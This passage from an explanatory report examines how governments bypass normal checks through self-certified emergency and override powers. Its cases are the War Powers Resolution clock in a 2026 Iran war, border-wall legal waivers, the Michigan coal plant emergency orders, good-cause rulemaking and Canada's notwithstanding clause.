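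The law also let the two houses of Congress order the president to withdraw forces at any time by concurrent resolution, which he cannot veto. The 1983 *Chadha* ruling, which ended Congress's veto over national emergencies, put this power in serious doubt too. Congress then created a fast Senate procedure for joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

Only one of the several kinds of report under the War Powers Resolution starts its 60-day clock. Presidents have often avoided saying which kind they are sending and described a report only as "consistent with" the resolution, which lets them argue later that the clock never started.

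### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

The 1973 law does not define "hostilities", and the Obama administration relied on that omission in 2011. That March, American aircraft began bombing Libya with NATO allies to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. The law's 60-day limit ran out in May, but the operation continued until October.

The Obama administration argued that the American part in the campaign fell short of "hostilities", without claiming that the law was unconstitutional. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the mission was limited, no American troops were fighting on the ground, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and allies were by then flying most of the strikes. American drones were still firing missiles. *The New York Times* reported at the time that senior lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon had disagreed with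 this reading of the law, but Obama sided with the lawyers who accepted it.

Under this interpretation, oddly, a country that can bomb an enemy from a safe distance has less need to stop after 60 days than one whose soldiers are in danger, however many people the bombs kill. Congress did not settle the matter. On the same day in June 2011, the House refused both to authorize the operation and to restrict its funding.

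Other presidents found different ways around the deadline. President Biden treated each round of air strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria as a separate episode with its own 60-day deadline. Anderson credits Brian Finucane with naming this method "salami slicing".

### The clock in the Iran war

The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Trump reported to Congress on March 2 and announced a ceasefire on April 7. The 60-day deadline, counted from his report, fell on May 1, and that day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated".

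Anderson thinks this argument is weak because the law also applies when fighting is imminent. The navy had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and a blockade works only if ships expect the navy to use force. On April 19 American forces fired on an Iranian-flagged ship and seized it. In early May the government began escorting merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz, and Iranian forces reportedly attacked the Americans more than ten times in two days.

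Officials called the escort mission defensive and separate from the earlier war. But a separate operation that involved hostilities would have needed its own report to Congress, and by May 8 the administration had not publicly filed one. The administration did not count the mission under the earlier war's deadline, but it did not start a new deadline for it either.

Congress voted on the war repeatedly:

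| Date in 2026 | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | House, concurrent resolution | Failed, 213 to 214 |
| April 30 | Senate, joint resolution | Failed, 47 to 50 |
| May 19 | Senate, to move a joint resolution out of committee | Passed, 50 to 47 |
| June 3 | House, concurrent resolution | Passed |
| June 23 | Senate, the same concurrent resolution | Passed, 50 to 48 |
| July 23 | House, a second resolution | Passed, 214 to 208 |
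| July 23 | Senate, joint resolution | Failed, 47 to 49 |
| September 24 | Senate, a further resolution | Failed, 49 to 50 |

According to Zengerle's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (2026), the June vote was the first time since 1973 that both houses had used a concurrent resolution to direct a president to withdraw forces from hostilities. In 2019 both houses passed a joint resolution to end American support for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen, but Trump vetoed it. He could not veto the June resolution because it was concurrent, so he ignored it. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

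The fighting resumed on July 7. Trump accused Iran of breaking a June agreement by attacking merchant ships, and notified Congress of the renewed hostilities by letter. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) describes the letter as opening a new 60-day window. On this theory, a president could fight for almost two months, pause and start again indefinitely.

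Even the second window closed by September 7. Later that month, the Iran war powers measure failed in the Senate by one vote, with four Republicans in favor and one Democrat, John Fetterman, against, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*.

Democrats then won control of both houses in the November midterm elections, and many of their voters expect them to end the war. The party will still lack the votes to override a veto or overcome a Senate filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 of the 100 senators to defeat. On November 24, nearly nine months after the first strikes, Anderson (2026) wrote in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that the administration was still pursuing the war.

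### The case for leaving it to the president

The executive branch has long argued that one person can act faster and more discreetly than a legislature. In City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, the legal scholar Michael McConnell quotes Alexander Hamilton, who thought a single executive would supply "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". McConnell does not defend unlimited emergency power, and he credits George W. Bush with going to Congress for his wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

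Presidents also argue that Congress has acquiesced. Administrations of both parties have continued wars past the 60-day limit, and Congress has usually kept funding them. The 1973 law says that funding a war does not count as authorizing it, but executive-branch lawyers and some judges have treated funding as a sign of consent. Nixon went further, calling the law's limits unconstitutional when he vetoed it, and Trump has said the same about having to ask Congress after 60 days. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, raised a more practical objection in July, saying that forcing a withdrawal in the middle of the war would badly damage American credibility.

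Critics accept that a president must sometimes act before Congress can vote, but think such action takes only days. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, written by former executive-branch lawyers, notes that Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. It also cites a New York University collection of the unclassified reports that presidents have filed under the 1973 law. Nearly 40 of them concerned hostilities that presidents described as rescues, protection or responses to a threat, and 30 of those operations were over within two days. For most of the longer ones, Congress had already given its approval or soon did, or the president later claimed that it had.

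Those figures support allowing a short period of independent action, but not the assumption that every future crisis will be brief. The need for secrecy can justify not announcing a raid in advance, but not months of open bombing and blockade. The argument that Congress has acquiesced is stronger for the 2001 authorization, under which it has funded operations for two decades, than for the war in Iran. Just Security argues that after the June vote Trump was acting against the express will of Congress. Justice Jackson wrote in the 1952 steel case that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he does this.

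### Why the deadline did not bind

When the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day deadline passes in an unauthorized war, nothing automatically cuts off funding or cancels the commanders' orders. The president's own lawyers decide whether the clock has started, paused or restarted, so the executive branch interprets the deadline that is supposed to restrain it.

Someone outside the executive branch would have to enforce the 60-day limit, and courts have avoided doing so. Judges have dismissed earlier suits over the limit without deciding whether a president broke the law. Some called war powers a political question, and others found that the plaintiffs had not suffered the kind of personal injury that courts require. Members of Congress usually cannot show such an injury. Soldiers facing deployment have a better claim, but many would fear for their careers, and the military can reassign them,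 which may end the case.

The 150-day limit on Trump's Section 122 tariffs was easier to enforce than limits on the war, because an importer who received a bill on the 151st day could have sued for the money. The war harms far more people, but few of them can sue.

The deadline had some influence. In April Susan Collins became the second Republican senator to vote to end the war, citing the expiry of the 60-day deadline. Anderson sees a pattern of "conspicuous compliance", in which presidents adjust their operations to fit a legal argument because open defiance would make judges and Congress more likely to step in. That risk may have given Trump a reason to keep the spring ceasefire, but he resumed bombing in July.

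Two reform bills from Biden's presidency would shorten the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit to 20 days, define "hostilities" and cut off money for any operation that broke the rules, without Congress having to vote. Officials who kept spending would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids spending that Congress has not approved. In 1973 Congress used a funding ban to make Nixon stop bombing Cambodia. The president's lawyers could still argue that an operation fell outside the new definition, but officials who relied on that advice would be taking a legal risk themselves.

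Trump could veto either bill. Anderson sees a better opportunity in the annual defense bills, because a president who needs the money for a war will find it hard to veto the law that provides it.

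## Waivers and fast-track permits for border walls and power plants

Lawsuits over war powers usually fail because few people can show the kind of injury that courts require. People who live near a border wall or power plant, or who buy the plant's electricity, can show such an injury, so courts have more chances to examine an official's claim that a project cannot wait. Congress's wording of the exception determines how closely courts may examine that claim.

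### Waiving laws to build border barriers

In 1996 Congress let the attorney general waive two laws to build barriers on the Mexican border: the Endangered Species Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. A fence near San Diego still stalled for years, largely because California's coastal regulator objected. Congress widened the waiver power in 2005 through section 102 of the REAL ID Act.

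The secretary of homeland security may now waive "all legal requirements" that stand in the way of building border walls quickly, and has "sole discretion" to decide which ones do. A waiver takes effect when the department publishes it, and the power to issue waivers has no expiration date. The secretary does not have to claim that anything sudden has happened, so this power is even easier to trigger than national emergency powers.

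Congress also limited court challenges to waivers. Courts may hear only claims that a waiver violates the Constitution, and challengers must file within 60 days. The losing side cannot go to an appeals court and can only ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

Secretaries have used the power unevenly:

| Period | Waivers | Laws covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2008 | 5 | More than 30 in the largest |
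| 2009–2016 | None | None |
| 2017–2020 | More than 20 | Often dozens at once |
| 2021–2024 | 1, for part of Texas in 2023 | 26 |
| 2025–2026 | At least 13 | About 30 in several |

The figure in the last row is a minimum. It includes an August 2025 waiver of 31 laws in the Rio Grande Valley, recorded in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS waives statutory requirements to expedite border wall projects*, and nine waivers from October 2025, reported in the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *DHS Issues Nine Waivers for Border Wall*. The other three waivers cover the Big Bend region of West Texas. The department issued more waivers in October 2025 than in George W. Bush's entire presidency.

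### The Big Bend waivers

The Department of Homeland Security issued the three Big Bend waivers in 2026 and amended two of them. The government says the waivers cover more than 300 miles of border. The challengers say they cover roughly 430 miles, according to Law360's *Groups Seek Win In Suit Over Big Bend Border Wall Waivers*.

In June, Secretary Markwayne Mullin extended the waivers to Big Bend National Park. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Waives Environmental Laws to Blast Border Barriers, Roads* (2026) calls this the first time the government had set aside a broad range of environmental laws in a national park. The center is one of the groups suing. Bubenik's *Trump administration will bypass environmental laws for border project in Big Bend* (2026) reports that border officials said they would not build a 30-foot wall in the park but planned vehicle barriers,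 surveillance equipment and better patrol roads.

A secretary can also use a waiver to respond to a lawsuit. A local development body in Presidio, Texas, sued in June because it feared that levee work could flood the city. It claimed border agencies had broken the Rivers and Harbors Act by failing to coordinate with other parts of the government. Two weeks later, the administration waived that act for the project (Cantrell, 2026, *Trump admin responds to border wall lawsuit by waiving a law*).

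Landowners must sue within 60 days of the secretary's decision, so they may have to file before they know what the department will build. When the department issued its July waiver, it had not specified what it would build throughout the area, according to Texas Public Radio's *DHS waives environmental laws for border barriers and roads from Big Bend* (2026).

A river guide, the Center for Biological Diversity and a group that looks after a historic church brought the main case against the Big Bend waivers. The law allows barriers in areas of "high illegal entry", and they argued that Big Bend is not one. A federal judge in Texas blocked the waivers on October 2, 2026. Law360's *DHS Can't Waive Laws For Big Bend Wall, Texas Judge Says* reports that he found illegal entry there comparatively low. Solicitor General D. John Sauer replied in *Application for a Stay of the Injunction* that agents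 had caught more than 89,000 people in the Big Bend sector over five years, and that a 300-mile gap would attract smugglers as other routes closed.

On November 9, 2026, the Supreme Court let construction resume in *Mullin v. Friends of the Ruidosa Church* without settling which side was right. It said the judge had probably lacked the power to hear the claim. The challengers had relied on the major questions doctrine, which several justices had also invoked against the 2025 tariffs, and argued that it was a constitutional rule because it protects Congress's power to make law. The Court answered that the doctrine helps judges interpret statutes, so a claim based on it is still a claim that an official went beyond what a statute allows. Congress had barred such claims. Only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have left the judge's order in place, and she gave no reasons.

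The law therefore still contains the condition of "high illegal entry," but challengers can hardly ever enforce it. If a secretary applied the phrase to a quiet stretch of border, no court could correct him unless the waiver also violated the Constitution.

Congress chose this arrangement openly. The arguments for it are reasons to build barriers quickly, but they do not explain why nobody should check whether a particular place meets the condition that Congress set. In the Court's view, the law that lets the secretary waive environmental rules also shows that Congress preferred fast construction to the interests the challengers were defending. In 2025 Congress also set aside $46.5 billion for border barriers (Silverman, 2026, *Ketanji Brown Jackson breaks with SCOTUS on Big Bend border wall build*). A border official told the Court that the judge's order was costing the government nearly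 half a million dollars a day.

### Faster permits under the energy emergency

On January 20, 2025, President Trump declared a national emergency over energy. The order covered oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower and several other sources, but not wind or solar. Trump directed agencies to use any available emergency procedures to approve projects faster. In February, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against a resolution to end the emergency.

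The Interior Department, which manages much of the federal government's land, announced its fast-track procedures in April 2025. It set a target of about 14 days for an environmental assessment, the shorter kind of review, which it said could otherwise take a year. A full environmental impact statement would take about 28 days instead of two years. The department also shortened its consultations on endangered species and historic sites. Companies have to request the fast-track procedures. The first project to complete them was Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, whose review took 11 days.

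Fast-track permits shorten the ordinary review instead of skipping it, so a count of projects approved without review would put the bypass rate at zero. But the public has less time to read a technical document, find an expert and object. That may matter little for a small mine on land already disturbed by mining. It matters more for a large new project, because mistakes in the review are harder to find in 28 days and the damage may be permanent.

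The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in rivers and wetlands, already had an emergency procedure. Its regulations reserve the procedure for cases where waiting would endanger life, cause a significant loss of property or bring "immediate, unforeseen, and significant" economic hardship. A washed-out bridge is one example. In February 2025 the Corps labeled more than 600 pending applications as emergencies on its website, then removed the label after a public outcry and said it would review the list.

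In April 2025 the Army Corps of Engineers put a planned tunnel for the Line 5 oil pipeline, under the Straits of Mackinac in Michigan, on its emergency permitting track. Enbridge, the pipeline's owner, had applied for the permit five years earlier, so it is hard to call the need for the tunnel unforeseen. Fifteen states sued over the emergency procedures in May 2025, arguing that the country was producing more energy than ever.

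### The Campbell plant and its seven orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run without any declaration by the president. The secretary can do this during a war, or when he determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes". An order that conflicts with an environmental law expires after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it, and the law does not limit how many times.

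J.H. Campbell is a 64-year-old coal plant near Grand Rapids, Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, spent several years planning to close it on May 31, 2025. Michigan's utility regulator and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across 15 states, both approved the plan. Both found that new and expanded sources would more than replace the plant's output. On May 23, eight days before the closing date, the Energy Department ordered the plant to stay open.

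It has renewed the order about every three months since. The seventh order, issued on November 13, 2026, runs until February 12, 2027, according to the Ottawa News Network's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026). By then the orders will have kept the plant open for more than 20 months, though the law allows only 90 days at a time.

Consumers Energy put the cost of keeping the plant open for the first five weeks at $29 million. By November 2026 it had spent more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The company wants to recover the money from electricity customers, and in September federal regulators were still deciding how to divide the bill.

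Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the plant is needed to prevent blackouts, and the latest order also cites the risk of winter storms (Dwyer, 2026, *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms*). A stronger argument for the orders is that a company that closes an old coal plant and dismisses its workers may never be able to reopen it, whereas a plant kept open needlessly can close next year. In this respect the order works like a halting power, because it stops a closure and keeps a choice open. But customers will not get their $300 million back when the plant closes, and nobody can remove the smoke from the air. The argument would also justify keeping almost any old plant open indefinitely, since there is always some risk of a shortage.

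Michigan, two other states and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first order. On September 11, 2026, three judges unanimously ruled for them in the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Nina Pillard's opinion rests on three features of the law:

- **The wording:** a war, a sudden rise in demand and a shortage all suggest a risk of a substantial shortfall that calls for immediate action.
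- **The order of the provisions:** the subsections just before 202(c) let utilities coordinate voluntarily, and let a state or utility ask federal regulators to order a connection. Congress put the emergency power after them, which suggests a last resort.
- **The division of power:** for almost a century the states have decided which power plants to build and close. The federal government had used section 202(c) for short crises such as blackouts after extreme weather, and had left long-term planning to the states.

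The court concluded that the department may step in only when the danger calls for immediate action by the department itself rather than by the states. It warned that reading "emergency" more broadly, as the department did, "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

The judges examined the claim of urgency and rejected it, but the plant stayed open. The first order had expired in August 2025, more than a year before the court struck it down. Greene (2026), in *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power*, points out that the judges set aside only that order and did not tell the plant to close. Two months later Wright issued the seventh order. The Associated Press' *Defying court order, Trump admin again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026) calls this defiance. The department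 says it disagrees with the ruling and has asked the full court to rehear the case. An appeals court's ruling ordinarily does not formally take effect while such a request is pending, so the department may be exploiting a procedural delay without disobeying an order.

The 90-day limit was meant to keep these orders short, but it also helps the department avoid review. The ruling came almost 16 months after the first order, by which time five successive orders had expired. The department can cite a new reason for each renewal, such as summer heat or winter storms, and opponents have to challenge each renewal separately. Unless a court suspends an order while it considers the case, the order will nearly always expire before the court rules.

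By the end of 2025, the Energy Department had also used the power to order plants in Pennsylvania, Washington State, Indiana and Colorado to delay closing. The first Campbell order was number 3 for 2025. The November 2026 order was number 51 for that year, according to Headwaters Wire's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant available to meet emergency through February* (2026). Some of the orders in between dealt with real storms and many were renewals, so the numbers are not a count of separate emergencies, but they suggest that a power the court called "rarely used" is becoming routine.

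### Issuing rules without public comment

Federal agencies use a much older bypass when they write regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, and responds to the main points before it issues the final version. This often takes more than a year. An agency may skip the proposal and the comments if it finds for "good cause" that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish the finding and a short explanation with the rule.

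The three grounds cover different situations. Comment is impracticable when a danger is too urgent to wait for it, as when regulators find a crack in a type of aircraft wing. It is unnecessary when the change is trivial. It is contrary to the public interest when advance notice would defeat the rule's purpose. For example, if an agency announced that it was considering a price freeze, sellers would raise their prices first.

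The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in its 2012 report *Federal Rulemaking* that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal for public comment. A major rule is usually one with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Agencies cited the good cause exception for 77 percent of the major rules issued without a proposal, and other exceptions for the rest. They therefore used good cause to skip this step for about 27 percent of all major rules.

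The figure is old, and it does not show how many of the claims were weak. Congress sometimes orders an agency to issue a rule within a few months, which leaves little time for comment. Agencies often invited comments after such a rule took effect, but the auditors found that agencies did not always respond. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule. Late comments can therefore repair some of the damage if someone makes the agency consider them.

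Courts examine agencies' claims that a rule is too urgent for public comment more closely than almost any other official claim of urgency. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule that the Environmental Protection Agency had issued without comment to help Navistar, a truck engine manufacturer. Navistar was about to run out of the credits it needed to sell engines that exceeded pollution limits, and the rule let it pay a penalty instead. The court ruled that one company's failure to prepare for a standard its competitors had met was not an emergency. Two years later, in *Sorenson Communications v. FCC*, the same court said it would decide for itself whether an agency had good cause to skip public comment. The agency had claimed that a federal fund was about to run out of money, but the court rejected the claim for lack of evidence.

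Courts do let agencies skip public comment when the danger is plain. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require COVID-19 vaccination for many health workers without prior comment, because officials wanted the rule in place before winter. The challengers objected that the government had taken two months to write the rule, but five justices thought that was not too slow for a genuine emergency. Other appeals courts defer to agencies more than the D.C. Circuit does, so the result can depend on where someone sues.

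In April 2025 Trump told agencies to use the good-cause exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful without public comment. The argument is that comment is "unnecessary" when the law leaves an agency no choice. This argument does not depend on urgency, and it would let an agency avoid comment by first deciding the legal question that opponents would want to contest.

### Who certifies the urgency and who can question it

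All of these triggers are largely self-certified, so the differences lie in what happens when someone objects.

| Bypass | Who certifies the urgency | Can a court look behind the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Border barrier waivers | Homeland Security secretary | Almost never; only constitutional claims, filed within 60 days |
| Interior reviews and Corps permits | The president for the emergency, the agency for each project | Rarely for the declaration; more easily for a permit that breaks the agency's own rules |
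| Section 202(c) orders | Energy secretary | Yes, but the order may expire first |
| Good cause exception | The agency that issues the rule | Yes, and it can strike the rule down |

Judicial review is most useful against the good cause exception because a regulation normally stays in force until somebody changes it, so a court that takes a year to decide can still cancel it. The agency has also had to publish its reasons, which gives judges something specific to test. Even so, agencies used this exception for more than a quarter of major rules. Courts can examine an agency's claim only if someone challenges it, and many of those rules probably had no determined opponent.

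How often officials have used a power also affects how judges read it. The D.C. Circuit treated the rarity of earlier section 202(c) orders as evidence that Congress had meant the power for short crises. In the Big Bend case, Sauer argued that the waivers were lawful partly because secretaries had issued similar ones "repeatedly for decades". Officials who repeatedly use a bypass without losing in court gain an argument for using it again, which gives opponents a reason to challenge even early uses that seem harmless.

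## Canada's notwithstanding clause

Canadian courts can ordinarily strike down a law that violates the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which took effect in 1982. Section 33 of the Charter, usually called the notwithstanding clause, lets a legislature keep such a law in force by declaring that it operates despite certain rights. The legislature can do this without an emergency. Section 33 is an override clause, a provision that lets a body act despite a right or rule that would otherwise bind it.

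The federal Parliament and the provincial legislatures can use section 33. They must put the declaration in a statute, so a minister cannot make one by regulation. The declaration lapses after five years, but the legislature can renew it any number of times. Provinces have used the clause, but according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33*, Parliament had never done so as of December 2024.

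| Rights a legislature can override | Rights it cannot override |
|---|---|
| Freedom of religion, expression, assembly and association (section 2) | The right to vote and to regular elections (sections 3–5) |
| Life, liberty and security, and protections in searches, arrests and trials (sections 7–14) | The right to enter, leave and move around Canada (section 6) |
| Equality before the law (section 15) | Language rights and minority-language schooling (sections 16–23) |

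Similar provisions elsewhere are stricter. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds Canada, lets governments suspend some rights only in a public emergency. Brosseau and Dodsworth (2024) point out in *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter*, a study for Canada's Library of Parliament, that the Australian state of Victoria adopted an override in 2006 but reserved it for "exceptional circumstances".

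### The bargain of 1981

Until 1982 only the British Parliament could make major changes to Canada's constitution. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wanted to transfer that power to Canada and add a charter of rights that courts would enforce. In September 1981 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that he could legally act alone, but that by convention he needed substantial support from the provinces. Several premiers feared that a charter would let unelected judges settle questions of public policy.

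Talks between Trudeau and the premiers had stalled by November 4, 1981. That day Jean Chrétien, the federal justice minister, worked out a compromise with the attorneys general of Ontario and Saskatchewan. The provinces would accept a charter of rights, and legislatures could override parts of it. The negotiators finished the text overnight without Quebec, whose government refused to sign it. Trudeau let the override cover freedoms such as speech and religion only if each use expired after five years. Women's groups then campaigned to protect section 28, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women, and the governments agreed to exempt it from the override.

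A section 33 declaration lasts at most five years, which is also the longest that a legislature can normally sit. As the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *What is the notwithstanding clause* (2018) explains, this gives voters a chance to respond at an election before the declaration expires. A government cannot use section 33 to delay that election, because the clause does not apply to the right to regular elections.

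The negotiators expected legislatures to use the clause rarely. The Canadian Bill of Rights, an ordinary statute from 1960, had a similar override. Parliament had used it only once in two decades, during the October Crisis of 1970, after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. Chrétien called section 33 a "safety valve", and the constitutional scholar Peter Hogg predicted that political opposition would keep its use rare.

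### Quebec's blanket override and *Ford v. Quebec*

In 1982, Quebec's government protested against the 1981 constitutional deal by having the legislature re-enact every existing law with a declaration invoking the notwithstanding clause. Until 1985, the legislature also added the declaration to every new law. Many of the laws had nothing to do with Charter rights. The practice largely stopped after a different party won the December 1985 election, and the legislature let the 1982 declarations expire.

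The Supreme Court considered the blanket declarations in *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), a challenge to Quebec's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French. Opponents argued that a legislature should have to name in words the rights it was overriding, so that the public could object. The Court disagreed and held that section 33 imposes "requirements of form only". A legislature could list only the section numbers and cover many laws with a single statute. Judges could not require it to show any link between the law and the rights it was overriding. The Court's one limit was that a declaration cannot apply retroactively.

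The Court also found that the sign ban violated freedom of expression. Quebec responded by passing Bill 178, which used section 33 to keep outdoor signs in French only while allowing other languages indoors. This was the first time a legislature had used the clause in response to a Supreme Court decision. Clifford Lincoln, a Quebec minister, resigned in protest.

When Bill 178's override reached its five-year limit in 1993, the legislature did not renew it and instead allowed other languages on outdoor signs as long as French was clearly predominant. The deadline forced the government to choose between defending the override again and changing the law, though it was not the only cause of the compromise.

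### Three uses in 36 years elsewhere

Brosseau and Dodsworth count only three laws outside Quebec that used the clause before 2018, and invoking it had little effect in any of the three cases. Yukon passed its law in 1982 but never brought it into force. Saskatchewan used the clause in 1986 to order striking government employees back to work, but the Supreme Court later held that such laws did not violate the Charter anyway. Alberta used it in 2000 to limit marriage to heterosexual couples, although only the federal Parliament can decide who may marry.

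Alberta's failed attempt to use the clause in 1998 shows how public opposition held governments back. The province had sterilized people it considered mentally unfit, and in the 1990s one of them, Leilani Muir, sued and won more than $740,000. On March 10, 1998, the government introduced a bill that capped such payments at $150,000 and used the clause to block further lawsuits. Simons's *Stripping Away Rights* describes an instant outcry from the press and public. The government withdrew the bill within 24 hours, according to historyofrights.ca, and later settled with victims out of court.

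### The return of the clause since 2018

From 2018 on, legislatures used the clause much more often:

| Year | Law | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Saskatchewan, funding for non-Catholic pupils at Catholic schools | The override never took effect, because an appeal court reversed the ruling that had prompted it |
| 2019 | Quebec's Bill 21, religious symbols at work | Renewed in 2024; Supreme Court upheld most of it in 2026 |
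| 2021 | Ontario, limits on election spending by outside groups | Courts struck it down under the right to vote |
| 2022 | Quebec's Bill 96, stronger protection for French | Override lapses in 2027 unless renewed |
| 2022 | Ontario, a contract imposed on school workers | Repealed within two weeks |
| 2023 | Saskatchewan, parental consent for pupils' new names and pronouns | Supreme Court hearing due in March 2027 |
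| 2025 | Alberta, an end to a teachers' strike | Teachers asked a court to suspend it in March 2026 |
| 2025 | Alberta, restrictions affecting transgender youth | Override lapses in 2030 unless renewed |
| 2025–2026 | Quebec's Bills 94 and 9, extensions of Bill 21 | Both passed |

Over these eight years, six of the laws came from outside Quebec, compared with three in the previous 36 years. Published totals vary with the method of counting. Koshan (2026), in *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta*, counts Alberta's two 2025 statutes as four uses, all within a month. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *The notwithstanding clause or how to avoid the Charter of Rights* puts the total since 1982 at more than two dozen, nearly half of them in Quebec in the 1980s.

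A judge struck down Ontario's limits on outside spending before elections as a violation of free expression, and in 2021 the legislature passed them again under section 33. Opponents then argued that the limits also violated the right to vote, which the clause cannot override. Ontario's Court of Appeal agreed in 2023, and the Supreme Court later did too, as Xtra Magazine's *Provinces' cavalier use of Notwithstanding Clause a dangerous sign* recounts.

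Public opposition defeated Ontario's next attempt. On November 3, 2022, the legislature imposed a contract on about 55,000 school support workers, such as caretakers and classroom assistants, and banned them from striking. They walked out the next day despite the threat of heavy fines. Many schools closed, and other unions prepared to strike in support. On November 7 Premier Doug Ford promised to repeal the law if the workers returned. The legislature repealed it a week later and declared that it had never been in force.

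Three years later Alberta did much the same to its teachers and did not back down. Its Back to School Act ended a strike and lockout, imposed the terms of employment and set large penalties for any further strike. Global News' *Notwithstanding Clause* reported that more than four months later the act was still in force and the teachers were asking a judge to suspend it.

### The Bill 21 ruling

Bill 21 bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees in Quebec from wearing religious symbols such as headscarves, turbans and crosses at work. The legislature invoked section 33 when it passed the bill in 2019, before any court had considered the law. Lower courts upheld most of it. The Supreme Court heard the appeal over four days in March 2026 and ruled on November 27.

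In the Supreme Court of Canada's *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), six of the seven judges held that Quebec had used the clause validly. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature needs no earlier court decision, pressing objective or other justification to use the clause, according to CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026).

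Some lawyers had hoped that other parts of the constitution would limit the use of section 33. Webber (2023) pointed out in *The Notwithstanding Clause and the Precedent in Ford* that the 1988 judgment interpreted only section 33 and left that question open. The Court has now rejected the most promising of these arguments. It held, by four votes to three, that section 28, the guarantee of equality between men and women, only guides the reading of other rights and cannot defeat an override. The judges unanimously found that Bill 21's ban on face coverings could not apply to members of the legislature, because it infringed the democratic rights in section 3.

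Four of the seven judges also said that a court may examine a law protected by section 33 and declare that it violates the Charter, though the law would remain in force. One of them, Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, thought such a declaration would help voters by "informing citizens how their representatives have chosen to temporarily override rights and freedoms" (Mach, 2026, *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*).

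The Court issued no declaration about Bill 21 because only three of those four judges wanted one. The fourth, Justice Sheilah Martin, would have struck the law down under section 28 and saw no need to add a declaration. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, therefore doubts that the ruling binds other courts on this point. Martin has since left the Court, and the six remaining judges from the case are evenly split. Nine judges are due to hear the Saskatchewan pronoun case in March 2027, and the three who have not yet given a view will probably decide the matter.

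### The argument over the last word

Trudeau said in 1981 that the clause gave the last word to elected representatives instead of the courts. Supporters argue that judges applying broad phrases such as "freedom of association" will sometimes get them wrong, and that a legislature needs a remedy easier than amending the constitution. They add that where judges always have the final say, as in the United States, politicians fight harder over who becomes a judge. Saskatchewan's record gives some support to the argument about judicial error. The province used the clause in 1986 and 2018 in response to lower-court rulings, and in both disputes a higher court later ruled for the government.

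The argument for the clause is weaker when a legislature uses it before any court has ruled. Paul Weiler, an early academic supporter, thought that legislators who re-enacted a law after a court had struck it down were more likely to be right than the judges. He assumed they would take that political risk only if they had strong convictions and wide public support. When Quebec's legislature applied the clause to Bill 21, it had no court judgment to disagree with. Macfarlane (2026) says in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong* that by attaching the clause at once, the government implicitly admitted that the law violated the Charter.

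Waiting for a court ruling before invoking the clause would produce a public judgment about what the law does to people's rights. It would also give the government a chance to narrow the law, even if it still intends to override the ruling. A government could object that litigation takes years and that waiting achieves little in that case.

Critics also doubt that elections can protect minorities, because people need constitutional rights most when a majority wants to restrict them, and voters are then unlikely to punish a government for doing so. *Infirmer Ford*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, argues that the Supreme Court should overrule its 1988 decision and let judges confine the clause to exceptional cases, an approach the Court has now rejected. Legislatures could still limit their own use of the clause. Mene (2025), in *The Pre-emptive Use of Section 33 of the Charter*, recommends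 real public consultation and earlier mandatory reviews, and in May 2026 a member of Quebec's legislature introduced a bill to restrict the clause's use there.

### What kept use rare and what changed

Governments once avoided the notwithstanding clause and now use it, partly because court rulings have changed which rights the Charter protects. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that the Charter did not protect a right to strike, but in 2015 it held that it did. Laws that order strikers back to work now need the clause's protection, which they did not need before. The wording of section 33 and the rules in *Ford* cannot explain the change, because they were the same in the 1990s as in 2025.

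The larger change is in how much political backlash governments expect from an override, which depends a good deal on whose rights they override. Alberta's sterilization victims had the public's sympathy, and Ontario's school workers could close schools. Religious minorities in Quebec and transgender pupils in Saskatchewan are small groups with little such power, and many voters favored the laws that restricted them.

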